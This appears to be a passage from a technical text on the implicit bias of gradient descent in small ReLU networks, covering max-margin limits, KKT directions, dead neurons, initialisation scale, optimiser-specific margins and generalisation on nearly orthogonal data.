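The formulas do not depend on the starting point, provided the run stays in the cone. In the two-neuron ReLU network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, by contrast, the starting weights permanently affect how far the boundary is from its best position at a given weight norm. They trained the network from 10,000 random starts, and 2,368 runs fitted the data. For about a tenth of those runs, their formula implies that the boundary takes more than 10⁴³ steps to come within 0.01 of its best position.

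The difference arises because b keeps changing sign. Late in training, the network of Smorodinsky and colleagues has four weights but only two signed points, so two combinations of the weights never change. The three-point network also has only two distinct signed points at any moment. But when b changes sign, a third can replace one of them, and over time the three together can move the weights in every direction.

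### Runs that end in the dead region

A run can leave the cone only through the side that borders the dead region. This happens when b > 0 and

2η(A − 2B) ≥ |w| + b,

so the middle point must be much more wrong than the endpoints. The step then lowers b so far that both neurons switch off on all the data, which freezes w and b for good.

With starting values w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and g = 1, the network initially gives the middle point a 77% probability of the wrong label and the endpoints a 21% probability. Any learning rate of 0.45 or more moves the parameters into the dead region on the first step. With η = 0.5, for example, w becomes 0.41 and b becomes −0.45. Over the following steps g approaches log 2, and the network ends up giving every input a 67% probability of the label +1.

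A run stays in the cone forever if, at the start, either η is at most |w|/2, or η is at most 1 and 2g is less than |w| + b. Neither condition requires η to be below the edge-of-stability threshold. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they don't carry over unchanged when the loss includes a penalty on large weights. Nguyen and colleagues give a starting point from which a run with η = 0.75 stays in the cone without a penalty but leaves it on the first step when they add half the squared weight norm to the loss.

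*The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) gives an exact learning-rate limit for an even smaller case, a single ReLU neuron with equal input and output weights. When the loss is half the squared error and the input and target are both 1, a neuron that starts in a suitable range never dies if the learning rate is at most √27/2 − 1 (about 1.598). Above that limit, typical runs end with a dead neuron, but the neuron takes longer to die the closer the learning rate is to the limit. The solution becomes unstable at a learning rate of 1, so instability and neuron death have separate thresholds here too.

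Runs that start in the linear region may or may not reach the cone. In this region, w gets no gradient, and b and g move together until the common output 2b + g reaches log 2, where all gradients vanish. From w = 1, b = 2 and g = 0, one step with η = 1 lowers b to 0.11 and puts the network in the cone. From w = 0.1, b = 1 and g = 0, training with small steps stops at b ≈ 0.48, still outside the cone. If w starts at exactly 0, it stays at 0 and the network can never fit the data.

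### A loss spike followed by a very small loss

A very large step does not always put the network in the dead region. Suppose 0 < b < |w| at the start, and the middle point is more wrong than each endpoint but less than twice as wrong, so that B < A < 2B. Nguyen and colleagues proved that if η is large enough, the loss jumps to about (2B − A)η after one step. The loss is exponentially small in η after the second step if 2B − A is above 1/3, but this takes five steps if 2B − A is below 1/3. If A is more than 2B, a large enough step leads directly to the dead region.

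This is what happens from w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and g = −0.1 with η = 256:

| Step | \|w\| | b | g | Endpoint margin | Middle margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 230.7 | −38.2 | 96.0 | 288.5 | −96.0 | 96.0 |
| 2 | 230.7 | −38.2 | −160.0 | 32.5 | 160.0 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

After the first step, the network is extremely confident in the wrong label for the middle point. The endpoints contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the second step lowers g by 256 and changes little else.

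The network is now far more confident than a run with η = 1 becomes in a million steps, but its boundary is worse. The boundary lies at |x| = 0.86, close to the endpoints, and the normalised margin is 0.115, about a quarter of the best value. Because the gradients are now tiny, the boundary will stay there for a very long time. In the experiments, b was still negative after 3,000 steps, and the formula 5/(ηt) only falls to the loss this run has already reached when t is about 10¹².

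### Steps that grow with the weights

Because η ≤ |w|/2 is always safe and |w| keeps growing, the learning rate can grow too. Nguyen and colleagues set it to κ|w| at each step, where κ is a constant of at most ¼. The weights approach the same direction as before, but the loss falls like 5/(2κt log t) instead of 5/(ηt). With κ = ¼, the formulas give a loss of 7 × 10⁻⁷ at step 1,000,000, about a seventh of the value for η = 1. The faster schedule barely improves the boundary, which is at 0.482 instead of 0.479.

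They also tried more aggressive schedules from 20 random starts in the cone. With steps of |w|/2, all 20 runs stayed in the cone and reached a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ after 20,000 steps. A step size of 1 divided by the current loss brought the median loss to about 10⁻²⁵ in 300 steps, but two runs died within two steps. With steps of |w|²/2, every run left the cone.

### When the two neurons are independent

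The model's two input weights are tied as w and −w, which builds part of the answer into the network. Nguyen and colleagues also studied a version with separate weights w₁ and w₂. In that version, a perfect classifier must have weights of opposite sign, both larger than |b| in absolute value. The max-margin solution still computes 2|x| − 1.

Staying in the corresponding cone is harder with separate weights. With tied weights, both endpoints increase |w|, so b can never overtake it. With separate weights, each endpoint increases the magnitude of only one weight, while both increase the shared bias. Even gradient flow can then leave the cone, so no learning rate is small enough to rule this out. For example, starting from w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, b = 0.9 and g = −5, b overtakes the magnitudes of both weights and the loss ends at log(27/4).

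If w₁ and w₂ start with the same sign, one of them must change sign before the network can fit the data. If b ≤ 0 as well, the tangent kernel at the start cannot separate the three examples, so a description of training that keeps the initial features fixed must fail.

For separate weights, they prove a local result. If the weights start with a component of at least 45.1 along the max-margin direction and at most 24.1 at right angles to it, they stay in the cone at any learning rate up to 1, and the average loss over T steps falls at least as fast as (log T)²/T. This starting condition is demanding, because a point on the max-margin ray with a component of 45.1 already has a margin of 15 on every example. The theorem bounds the loss but does not give the limiting direction.

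*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) studies related, simplified two-layer networks in which a useful neuron needs a nonzero bias. It finds that training learns such a neuron only if the learning rate is above a sharp threshold. In the three-point model the best bias is zero, so small learning rates don't have this disadvantage.

Switching may also matter less in wide networks. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) trained only the hidden biases of one-hidden-layer networks with a least-squares loss, and proved that the fraction of neurons that switch vanishes as the width grows. Nguyen and colleagues did see switching in networks with 16 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits. They tracked two images in each of two networks, and the set of active neurons changed at each of the last 149 of 10,000 steps, usually to a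 pattern that had occurred before. But they had picked these images because their patterns switched often earlier in training.

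## When many solutions fit, what decides which one is reached?

The three-point network has only one KKT direction, and it has the largest possible margin. Larger ReLU networks can have many KKT directions with different margins, and the theorem on homogeneous networks does not determine which of them gradient flow approaches. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) proved in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that the limit may not even be a local optimum of the max-margin problem. In that case, arbitrarily small changes to the limiting direction would increase the normalised margin.

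### A limit that is not a local optimum

One of their examples is a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden neurons,

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + a₂ max(0, w₂·x),

and two training examples, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose the first neuron starts out active on both examples, with a positive output weight, and the second starts out inactive on both.

The second neuron outputs zero on the data, so it gets no gradient and its weights never change. The first neuron must fit both examples alone. Its output weight and the second component of w₁ grow without limit. The first component of w₁ never grows, because it raises the margin of one example and lowers that of the other, and the example with the smaller margin has the larger gradient. The loss tends to zero, and θ approaches the direction of

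w₁ = (0, 2), a₁ = 2, w₂ = (0, 0), a₂ = 0.

At this length both margins are exactly 1 and ‖θ‖² is 8.

Now take a small ε > 0 and change the weights to

w₁ = (ε/2, 2 − 2ε), a₁ = 2, w₂ = (−√(2ε), 0), a₂ = √(2ε).

The first neuron contributes 1 on the first example and 1 − 2ε on the second, and the second neuron adds the missing 2ε, so both margins are still 1. Shortening w₁ reduces the squared norm by about 8ε and the second neuron adds 4ε, so ‖θ‖² falls to about 8 − 4ε. For ε = 0.1, it is 7.64.

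The KKT conditions do not reflect this improvement because they use only first derivatives. The second neuron's output is a product of two weights that are both zero at the limit, so changing each by a small amount δ changes the output only by order δ².

The best solution uses a separate neuron for each example, with w₁ along (1, ¼) and w₂ along (−1, ¼). Its squared norm is 3.88, which gives a normalised margin of 0.258, compared with 0.125 for the limit that gradient flow reaches. If the examples are instead at (1, h) and (−1, h), the limit has a squared norm of 2/h, while the best solution's is at most 4, so the gap between them grows without bound as h approaches 0.

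The problem persists under small changes to the two examples. If the neurons' directions and the signs of their output weights are random, the unlucky start occurs about 0.6% of the time, counting cases where either neuron is the active one.

### Where optimality does hold

Vardi and colleagues also found conditions that guarantee more than a KKT point. The table lists these conditions, assuming gradient flow has fitted the data. Networks without shared weights include those with missing connections but exclude convolutional networks.

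| Network | Condition on the limiting weights | What the limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | None | A global optimum |
| Linear, two layers, no shared weights | Every hidden neuron has nonzero input weights | A global optimum |
| ReLU, two layers, no shared weights | Every hidden neuron receives a nonzero input on every example | A local optimum, possibly not global |
| Linear, any depth, shared weights allowed | None | Each layer is optimal if the others stay fixed |
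| ReLU, any depth, shared weights allowed | Neurons in the given layer and above receive nonzero inputs on every example | That layer is locally optimal if the others stay fixed |

For ReLU networks, nonzero weights are not enough. Vardi and colleagues show this with four neurons and the examples (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all labelled +1. If each neuron starts pointing at its own example, it stays that way, and the limit has a squared norm of 8. Rotating all four neurons slightly in the same direction makes each example activate two of them, so a smaller squared norm gives the same margin. Once every neuron points halfway between two examples, a squared norm of 6 is enough. The original limit fails the condition in the third row because each neuron is perpendicular to two of the examples, so its input on them is exactly zero.

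Two-layer convolutional networks can fail to reach a local optimum even when all the inputs are nonzero. So can networks, including linear ones, that have three or more layers and missing connections. The positive results for ReLU networks are therefore quite narrow. Their conditions concern the limiting weights, so one cannot check them before training.

### Width

In the two-neuron example, training goes wrong because no neuron is active on just one of the examples. A neuron with a random direction has an 84% chance of being active on exactly one, so a network with dozens of neurons would almost certainly include the necessary ones.

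*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) took this to the limit of infinitely many neurons. A ReLU neuron's effect on the output depends on the direction of w, the sign of a and the product |a|‖w‖. For a given product, the neuron's squared norm a² + ‖w‖² is smallest when |a| and ‖w‖ are equal, and it is then twice the product. Minimising ‖θ‖² is therefore the same as minimising the sum of |a|‖w‖ over the neurons. The smallest such sum that can produce a given function is, up to conventions, its variation norm.

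Finding the function with the largest margin among those with a variation norm of at most 1 is a convex problem, although optimizing a finite network's weights is not. Chizat and Bach proved that gradient flow on an infinitely wide network reaches a global optimum of this convex problem, under several conditions. The initial neurons must cover every direction. The neurons' outputs must have Lipschitz gradients, which allows squared ReLU but not plain ReLU. The distribution of neuron directions, weighted by squared size, must also converge, as must each example's share of the gradient, but Chizat and Bach assumed this convergence and did not prove it.

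The starting condition matters, roughly, because each neuron grows in proportion to its current size, at a rate that depends on its direction. If the network were approaching a suboptimal solution, some unused direction would offer a higher growth rate than the ones in use. In a network with neurons in every direction, those near the unused direction would eventually outgrow the others. If all the neurons start out identical, they stay identical, and the network can never do better than a single neuron. The solution therefore depends partly on where training starts, unlike in a linear classifier.

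For plain ReLU, they have a partial result that treats the data as a continuous distribution and needs a regularity assumption that they consider too strong. The theorem gives no estimate of the width or the time required. Ji and Telgarsky extended the argument to finite networks, but the required width grows exponentially with the input dimension.

Training only the output layer leads to a different solution at any width. With the hidden layer fixed at random values, the network is a linear model, and gradient descent minimises the sum of a² instead of the sum of |a|‖w‖. Suppose 100 neurons are nearly identical. Dividing an output weight of 1 equally among them leaves the sum of |a| at 1 but reduces the sum of a² from 1 to 0.01. Training only the output layer therefore spreads each prediction over every neuron that helps at all, which in the limit gives the max-margin solution for a fixed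 kernel. When both layers are trained, a few well-placed neurons can produce most of the output.

Chizat and Bach saw this difference in experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons. On two-dimensional data, training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth curves. On 15-dimensional data in which only two coordinates carried information about the label, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer.

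### Starting with large weights

Suppose we multiply all the initial weights by a large number α and make the network's initial output zero. In a homogeneous network of order L, changing the direction of the weights by a small amount δ then changes the logits by an amount of order α^L·δ. A tiny change of direction is therefore enough to fit every label, and over such a short distance the network is almost linear in its weights, so its predictions approach the max-margin solution for the tangent kernel at the initial weights.

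Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, reconcile this with the KKT theorem, which holds for any finite initial scale α. They explain that the answer depends on which limit one takes first. For any chosen training loss, a large enough α keeps the network close to its linearisation until training reaches that loss, but if α is fixed, training for long enough moves the network away. With the squared loss, training ends at finite weights, so the effect of the initial scale is permanent.

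They calculated how long the effect lasts in a diagonal linear network. Its two-layer version is

f(x) = Σ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ,

with every u and v starting at α, so that f starts at zero. This is a linear classifier with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², but gradient descent changes u and v instead of β. While the network stays close to its linearisation, β moves towards the direction with the best margin relative to its Euclidean length. In the long run it moves towards the best margin relative to Σ|βᵢ|, because this sum is the smallest ‖θ‖² that produces β. The second criterion favours solutions in which few features have nonzero coefficients.

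A single signed point at (1, 2) shows the change. The Euclidean solution has β₁/β₂ = 0.5, and the long-run solution has β₁ = 0. Gradient flow on the exponential loss gives β₁ = 2α² sinh(4s) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(8s), where s is the integral of the loss over time. The ratio therefore falls steadily from 0.5 to 0, but the loss at which it falls depends enormously on α:

| Initial scale α | Margin when the ratio is 0.25 | Loss when the ratio is 0.25 | Loss when the ratio is 0.05 |
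|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 31 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻³⁵⁴ |
| 3 | 281 | 10⁻¹²² | 10⁻³¹⁸⁹ |
| 10 | 3,118 | 10⁻¹³⁵⁴ | 10⁻³⁵⁴³⁴ |

With α = 0.1, the network is halfway to the long-run solution while its confidence is still low, but with α = 3 it gets halfway only when the loss is lower than any practical training run reaches.

Moroshko and colleagues proved that with D layers and initialisation scale α, the linearised phase ends when the loss is about exp(−Cα^D) for some constant C. The initialisation therefore matters until the margins are comparable to α^D. Under gradient flow the loss falls roughly like 1/t, so the time needed to reach this point grows exponentially with α^D. In their simulations, even on tiny problems, neither the kernel solution nor the long-run solution described the network well at moderate scales and realistic losses.

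A ReLU network can also approach both solutions in turn. Chizat and Bach trained one from initial weights with a standard deviation of 40, using a small initial learning rate. Its decision boundary first approached the max-margin boundary for the tangent kernel, and later the max-margin boundary for the variation norm.

Weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, ends the influence of large initial weights much sooner. Lyu, Jin and colleagues studied this effect for small λ in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023). At first the weights keep nearly the same direction while their length shrinks like αe^(−λt), which reaches 1 at time (log α)/λ. They proved that the network matches the tangent-kernel solution until shortly before that time and moves to a KKT solution shortly after it. The proof covers smooth homogeneous networks, so it excludes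 ReLU networks.

Their experiment on addition modulo 97 did use a two-layer ReLU network, trained on 40% of all pairs of numbers. The network fitted the training set within a million steps. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed near chance until it had trained for about ten times as long, then jumped to 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. With their learning rate of 0.002 and λ = 10⁻⁴, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of e every 5 million steps, so the delay is about what the theory predicts. Larger initial weights or a smaller λ delayed the jump further. Without weight decay, the network still reached perfect accuracy eventually, but gradually.

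### Starting with small weights

If the initial weights are tiny, all the examples count nearly equally in the gradient, as they do early in training a linear classifier, and no neuron's gradient depends on the other neurons. A neuron with a positive output weight moves towards the sum of the signed points of the examples that activate it, and one with a negative output weight moves away from that sum.

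The neuron's length grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the length of that sum, while the part of w in other directions hardly grows. If its length grows from 0.001 to 0.1 while the part in other directions stays at 0.001, the neuron ends up within about 1% of its preferred direction, and the network's output is still small. Smaller initial weights leave more time for this early alignment, which makes it more exact.

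*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) illustrates the process with 50 neurons on a two-dimensional dataset. The neurons first separated into two aligned groups, one for each class, and a third group that was inactive on all the data. The aligned neurons grew only after this separation, and the loss fell in two sharp drops. In a similar example in *Compressive Sensing* (2026), the neurons point in just three directions after 3,000 steps. That text describes the extension to networks with more than two layers as wide open.

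Early alignment would help a wider network on the examples (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). A neuron active on only one of them grows at a rate proportional to the length of that example, 1.03. A neuron active on both grows at a rate proportional to the length of their sum, 0.5. Suppose one neuron of each kind starts with a length of 0.001 and a matching positive output weight. When the faster one reaches a length of 1, the slower one is still at about 0.03. Small initial weights therefore favour the neurons that the best solution uses. They cannot help the two-neuron network with the unlucky start, because it has no neuron that is active on only one example.

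### The data

Early alignment also explains how the arrangement of the training examples can determine the final solution. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021), Lyu, Li and colleagues followed the training of two-layer leaky-ReLU networks from small random weights to the limit. They assumed that the data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every example x the dataset also contains −x with the opposite label.

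On such data, every network with the largest normalised margin is a linear classifier. We can see why by replacing each neuron (a, w) with two, (a, w)/√2 and (−a, −w)/√2. This keeps the norm the same and makes the output at x the average of f(x) and −f(−x). The new margin of x is therefore the average of the old margins of x and −x, which cannot be below the smallest old margin. The leaky ReLU φ with slope r for negative inputs satisfies φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + r)z, so each pair of neurons computes a linear function.

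For some symmetric datasets, KKT directions with curved boundaries also exist, so the late-phase theorem alone cannot prove that training reaches the linear one. The proof also uses early alignment. While the weights are near zero, the symmetry cancels the effect of the ReLU kinks, and every neuron turns towards either the average signed point or its opposite. The network then behaves like one with only two neurons, which converges to the max-margin linear classifier.

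The theorem holds with probability 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) for m neurons, provided the initial weights are small enough. It fails if all the neurons turn the same way, which happens half the time with two neurons and 0.2% of the time with ten.

The result is fragile. Lyu and colleagues showed that adding three examples to any linearly separable dataset can make a leaky-ReLU network converge to a linear classifier with a suboptimal margin. Let w* be the max-margin direction of the original data and let v be a direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The new examples all have label +1 and lie at

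Hw*, εw* + Kv and εw* − Kv,

where H and K are large and ε is small. The first one is so far out that it dominates the early gradient and aligns the neurons with w*. The other two are arranged like (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼): they are far apart, share a label and lie just on the correct side of the straight boundary. A network with separate neurons for them could achieve a larger margin by bending the boundary. The trained network instead converges to the function ½φ(w*·x), which a single neuron can compute and whose boundary is straight.

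A suboptimal margin does not necessarily mean that the network has learned poorly. If a linear rule produced the labels, the straight boundary may well do better on new data, despite its smaller margin.

For some datasets, the choice among KKT directions makes no difference to the margin. Lyu and colleagues point to data in which each training input, used as a weight vector, defines a linear classifier that separates the classes. Every KKT direction of a two-layer ReLU network then has the largest possible margin. (Nearly orthogonal data also allow a detailed description of the limit.)

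### The update rule

All of these results measure the size of θ by its Euclidean length. That choice comes from gradient descent, because among all small steps of a given Euclidean length, the one along the negative gradient lowers the loss fastest. Measuring the length of a step differently gives a different steepest-descent algorithm. A linear classifier with one signed point at (1, 2) shows the effect:

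| Measure of a step's length | Algorithm | Direction of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Gradient descent | (1, 2) |
| Largest change in any weight | Sign descent | (1, 1) |
| Sum of the absolute changes | Coordinate descent | (0, 1) |

Each of these directions maximises the margin relative to the corresponding measure of the weights. Coordinate descent approaches the same classifier as gradient descent does on the diagonal network above, so the solution depends on both the algorithm and how the weights enter the model.

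*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for homogeneous networks, including ReLU networks, trained by steepest descent in any norm with infinitely small steps. Once the exponential loss is below 1, the smoothed margin with that norm in its denominator never falls. Any limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions of the problem that minimises the same norm, though the theorem does not show that the direction converges. The proof that the margin never falls is shorter than Lyu and Li's. It needs only Euler's identity and two facts about the speed of the weights, measured in the chosen norm: the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of the speed, and the norm of the weights cannot grow faster than the speed.

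When the small stabilising constant in Adam's denominator is negligible, Adam's steps resemble those of sign descent. Muon averages the gradient of each weight matrix over recent steps and sets all the singular values of the result to 1. That is steepest descent when one measures a matrix by its largest singular value. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, an analysis from February 2026, shows which measure of θ replaces the Euclidean length for each optimiser:

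| Optimiser | Measure of θ in the max-margin problem |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Euclidean length |
| Adam, or sign descent with momentum (Signum) | Largest absolute value of any weight |
| Muon | Largest singular value of any weight matrix |
| Muon for the matrices, Adam for the other weights | The larger of the two measures above, rescaled by the ratio of the learning rates |

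The limiting direction is provably a KKT direction for the measure in question, but under stricter conditions than for gradient flow. The network must be homogeneous and continuously differentiable in its weights, as with squared ReLU. The optimiser must run in continuous time, with a learning rate that falls faster than t^(1/L − 1) but still adds up to infinity. A two-layer squared-ReLU network with both layers trained has L = 3, so the rate must fall faster than t^(−2/3), which rules out a constant rate. The theorems assume that the direction of the weights converges to a limit with a positive margin, whereas Ji and Telgarsky proved convergence for gradient flow. For Adam, the analysis also sets the stabilising constant to zero and requires a learning rate that never rises.

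The proof would extend to plain ReLU if each neuron eventually stayed either on or off for each training example. This did not appear to happen in the paper's MNIST experiments, where two-layer networks learned to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 images until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. The predicted pattern still held for both ReLU and squared ReLU. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and Signum the largest margins relative to the biggest weight, and Muon the largest spectral margin.

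Adam's stabilising constant is small in practice, but not zero. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a two-layer network to distinguish two digits, using the default constant of 10⁻⁸. After the network fitted the data, Adam first increased the margin relative to the largest weight, as sign descent does. Later that margin fell and the Euclidean margin slowly rose, which agrees with the theory for a fixed constant. This second phase began only after the loss fell below 10⁻⁷, so sign descent probably describes an ordinary Adam run better.

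The margin that an optimiser increases late in training is only part of the explanation. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on labels from a smaller network with few nonzero weights, a task that should suit coordinate descent. Smaller initial weights led to larger final margins. In some runs, they used gradient descent until every label was fitted and then switched to coordinate descent. The switch improved test accuracy only slightly, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. Much of the difference in the final networks' accuracy on new data was therefore decided before the networks fitted every label.

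## What do the learned networks look like, and do they generalise?

On high-dimensional data, the KKT conditions can leave only one possible limit. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so training on one example hardly changes the network's output on the others. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, used this near-orthogonality to fully describe the limit of gradient flow for two-layer leaky-ReLU networks.

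They trained only the hidden weights and fixed each output weight a at 1/√m or −1/√m, where m is the number of neurons. We can call neurons positive or negative according to the sign of a. Let r be the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs, let all n training inputs have length R, and let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. The theorem requires

R² ≥ 3np/r³.

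For a fixed r, inputs with d independent Gaussian features satisfy this condition with high probability once d is larger than about n² log n, whatever their labels.

### Why the weight matrix has rank two

The KKT conditions express each neuron's weights as a combination of the training inputs:

w = a Σ λₖ yₖ φ′ₖ xₖ.

Here φ′ₖ is the slope of the activation at this neuron on example k, which is 1 or r. Taking the inner product with one training input xᵢ separates that example's own contribution from the rest:

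w·xᵢ = a (λᵢ yᵢ φ′ᵢ R² + Σ λₖ yₖ φ′ₖ xₖ·xᵢ), summed over k ≠ i.

If the first term is larger, w·xᵢ has the same sign as a·yᵢ. To show that it is larger, Frei and colleagues first bound the coefficients. A very large λᵢ would make the margin of example i exceed 1, but the KKT conditions then require λᵢ to be zero. A very small λᵢ would leave the margin below 1, because the other examples contribute little. Every λᵢ therefore lies between 1/(2R²) and 3/(2r²R²). The first term is then larger than r/2 in absolute value, and the sum is smaller than 3np/(2r²R²), which is at most r/2 by the condition on the data.

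So every positive neuron has a positive input on examples labelled +1 and a negative input on examples labelled −1. The slopes φ′ₖ are then the same for all positive neurons, and the formula gives them the same weight vector v. The negative neurons likewise share a vector u. The hidden weight matrix therefore has at most two distinct rows, so its rank is at most two however wide the network is.

Since every λ is positive, every training example has a margin of exactly 1. Fixing the slopes also makes the max-margin problem convex in v and u, with a single solution, so its only KKT point is the global optimum. Frei and colleagues also prove that gradient flow gets below the loss threshold from any starting weights, whereas the general late-phase theorems assume that it does.

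The network's decision boundary is a flat hyperplane, although the network itself is not linear. If there are m₁ positive and m₂ negative neurons, let

z = (m₁v − m₂u)/√m.

When v·x and u·x are both positive, f(x) = z·x, and when both are negative, f(x) = r·z·x. When v·x and u·x have opposite signs, f(x) and z·x both have the same sign as v·x. So the predicted label is always the sign of z·x.

This linear classifier may not have the largest possible margin, but its normalised margin is at least (κ + r)/2 times the maximum, where κ = √(min(m₁, m₂)/max(m₁, m₂)). With equal numbers of positive and negative neurons and r = 0.1, the margin is at least 55% of the maximum. The actual shortfall can be much smaller than this bound allows. Frei and colleagues use a three-example dataset to show that z can be suboptimal. When the only nonzero inner product between different examples is −0.01 and r is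 ½, the margins under z are 1.202, 1.202 and 1.200, whereas the max-margin classifier would make them equal.

### Gradient descent from random weights

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) studied similar networks and data, but used ordinary gradient descent with a small constant learning rate and included plain ReLU networks. If the initial random weights are sufficiently small, the loss falls like 1/t and the weight norm grows like log t, which are Lyu and Li's rates for order 1.

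The margins of all the training examples also become equal relative to the weight norm. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, each example's margin q grows mainly through its own gradient, at a rate proportional to e^(−q). Every margin is therefore log t plus a bounded amount. Examples with smaller margins get larger gradients, which keeps the differences between margins bounded. The norm keeps growing, so these differences divided by the norm tend to zero. Kou and colleagues do not prove that the weights converge in direction. If the weights do converge in direction, the limit is a KKT direction in the leaky-ReLU case.

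Both papers describe the shape of the weight matrix by its stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 1 for a rank-one matrix and changes smoothly when small singular values appear. For leaky ReLU, Kou and colleagues prove that it tends to 1 for the positive neurons and for the negative neurons separately. After a finite time, each neuron's inputs have the signs that the KKT argument predicts, so all neurons of one sign move in parallel. Their initial differences stay bounded while their common part grows like log t, so the stable rank approaches 1 at the rate 1/log t.

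For plain ReLU, Frei and colleagues prove only that the stable rank stays below a constant. On exactly orthogonal inputs it tends to about 2, because a neuron that is inactive on an example gets no gradient from it, and no other example can make the neuron active there. Each positive neuron therefore stays active on only the roughly half of the positive examples where it started active. A large matrix whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability also has a stable rank close to 2, since its average entry of ½ accounts for half of the sum of its squared entries. Frei and colleagues suspect that the flat decision boundary may not carry over to plain ReLU either.

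Frei and colleagues prove that, for a network with a smoothed leaky ReLU, the first step of gradient descent reduces the stable rank from the order of min(m, d) to a constant if the initial weights are small enough. Real images are not nearly orthogonal, but small initial weights had a similar effect on a ReLU network with 512 neurons trained on CIFAR-10. With the default initial weights, its stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps. With initial weights 50 times smaller, the stable rank dropped to 3.25 and began to rise only when a gap opened between training and test accuracy. The accuracy curves were essentially the same in both runs, so the lower rank did not improve accuracy on new images.

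### Finite weights with the squared loss

With the squared loss on similar data, the weights settle at finite values, and early training can affect them permanently. Lai and colleagues show this for one positive ReLU neuron that starts active on all the examples. The neuron fits the positive targets and soon switches off on the examples with negative targets, where it cannot reduce the loss any further. But those examples contribute to the first step, and their contribution stays in the weights, leaving them at a distance of order √(n/d) from the minimum-norm solution. If all the targets are positive, the distance is zero. With one positive and one negative neuron, each fits the targets of its own sign.

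In their simulations from random weights, if the neuron started out inactive on a positive example, it stayed inactive on that example and never fitted it.

In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied wider networks with both layers trained by gradient flow. In the limit of small initial weights, the loss stays almost constant for long periods between sudden drops. At each drop, one neuron grows from almost zero to its final size and fits every remaining example whose label matches its sign and on which it was active at the start of training. A short algorithm predicts the order and timing of the drops from the data and the initial weights, and its predictions matched a run with six neurons and 64 examples.

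Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples of its sign, so about log n neurons suffice for n examples. The minimum-norm solution instead uses one neuron for all the positive targets and one for all the negative targets. To find it, a network needs neurons that start out active on an entire class, which typically requires a width exponential in n. Town and colleagues prove that, for targets of 1 and −1, the squared norm of narrower networks is still at most five times the minimum, with high probability. If every neuron fitted exactly half of the remaining examples, the ratio would be about √½ + √¼ + √⅛ + …, or 2.4.

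### What a large margin guarantees

The classical argument that large margins help a classifier generalise comes from bounds on test error. Suppose a linear classifier without a bias term has a normalised margin of at least γ on n independent training examples, and no input is longer than R. For a γ chosen in advance, its error rate on new data is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2R/(γ√n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

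With R = 1, γ = 0.2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 11%. It doesn't depend on the number of features, so a classifier with far more weights than examples can still have a useful guarantee. It doesn't depend on the length of w either, so making w longer increases confidence without improving the bound. Similar bounds exist for networks, with norms of the weight matrices in place of ‖w‖.

But the bound gives no guarantee on the nearly orthogonal data where we know the limit best. For n exactly orthogonal inputs of length R, the max-margin direction is the sum of the signed points y·x. That sum has length R√n and an inner product of R² with each signed point, so the best normalised margin is R/√n whatever the labels are. The first term of the bound is then 2, which is already more than the maximum possible error rate of 1.

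Networks can still generalise on such data. Frei and colleagues give the example of two Gaussian clusters, where an input with label y is yμ plus independent noise of variance 1 in every feature. On nearly orthogonal data, z points almost exactly along the sum of the signed points, which is nμ plus noise of length about √(nd). A new input therefore gets an average score of n‖μ‖² in favour of its true label, with a standard deviation of about √(nd). With 20 training examples, 100 million features and ‖μ‖ = 100, the average is 200,000 and the standard deviation is about 45,000, so the network misclassifies about four new inputs in a million.

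The next table compares this case with three others that have the same numbers of examples and features. The table's values are typical for a classifier pointing along the sum of the signed points, and every input has a length of about 10,000.

| Data | Best normalised margin | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, ‖μ‖ = 100 | 2,238 | 0.0004% |
| The same, with 4 of the 20 training labels wrong | 2,237 | 0.4% |
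| Two clusters, ‖μ‖ = 20 | 2,236 | 43% |
| Four clusters in an XOR pattern | 2,236 | 50% |

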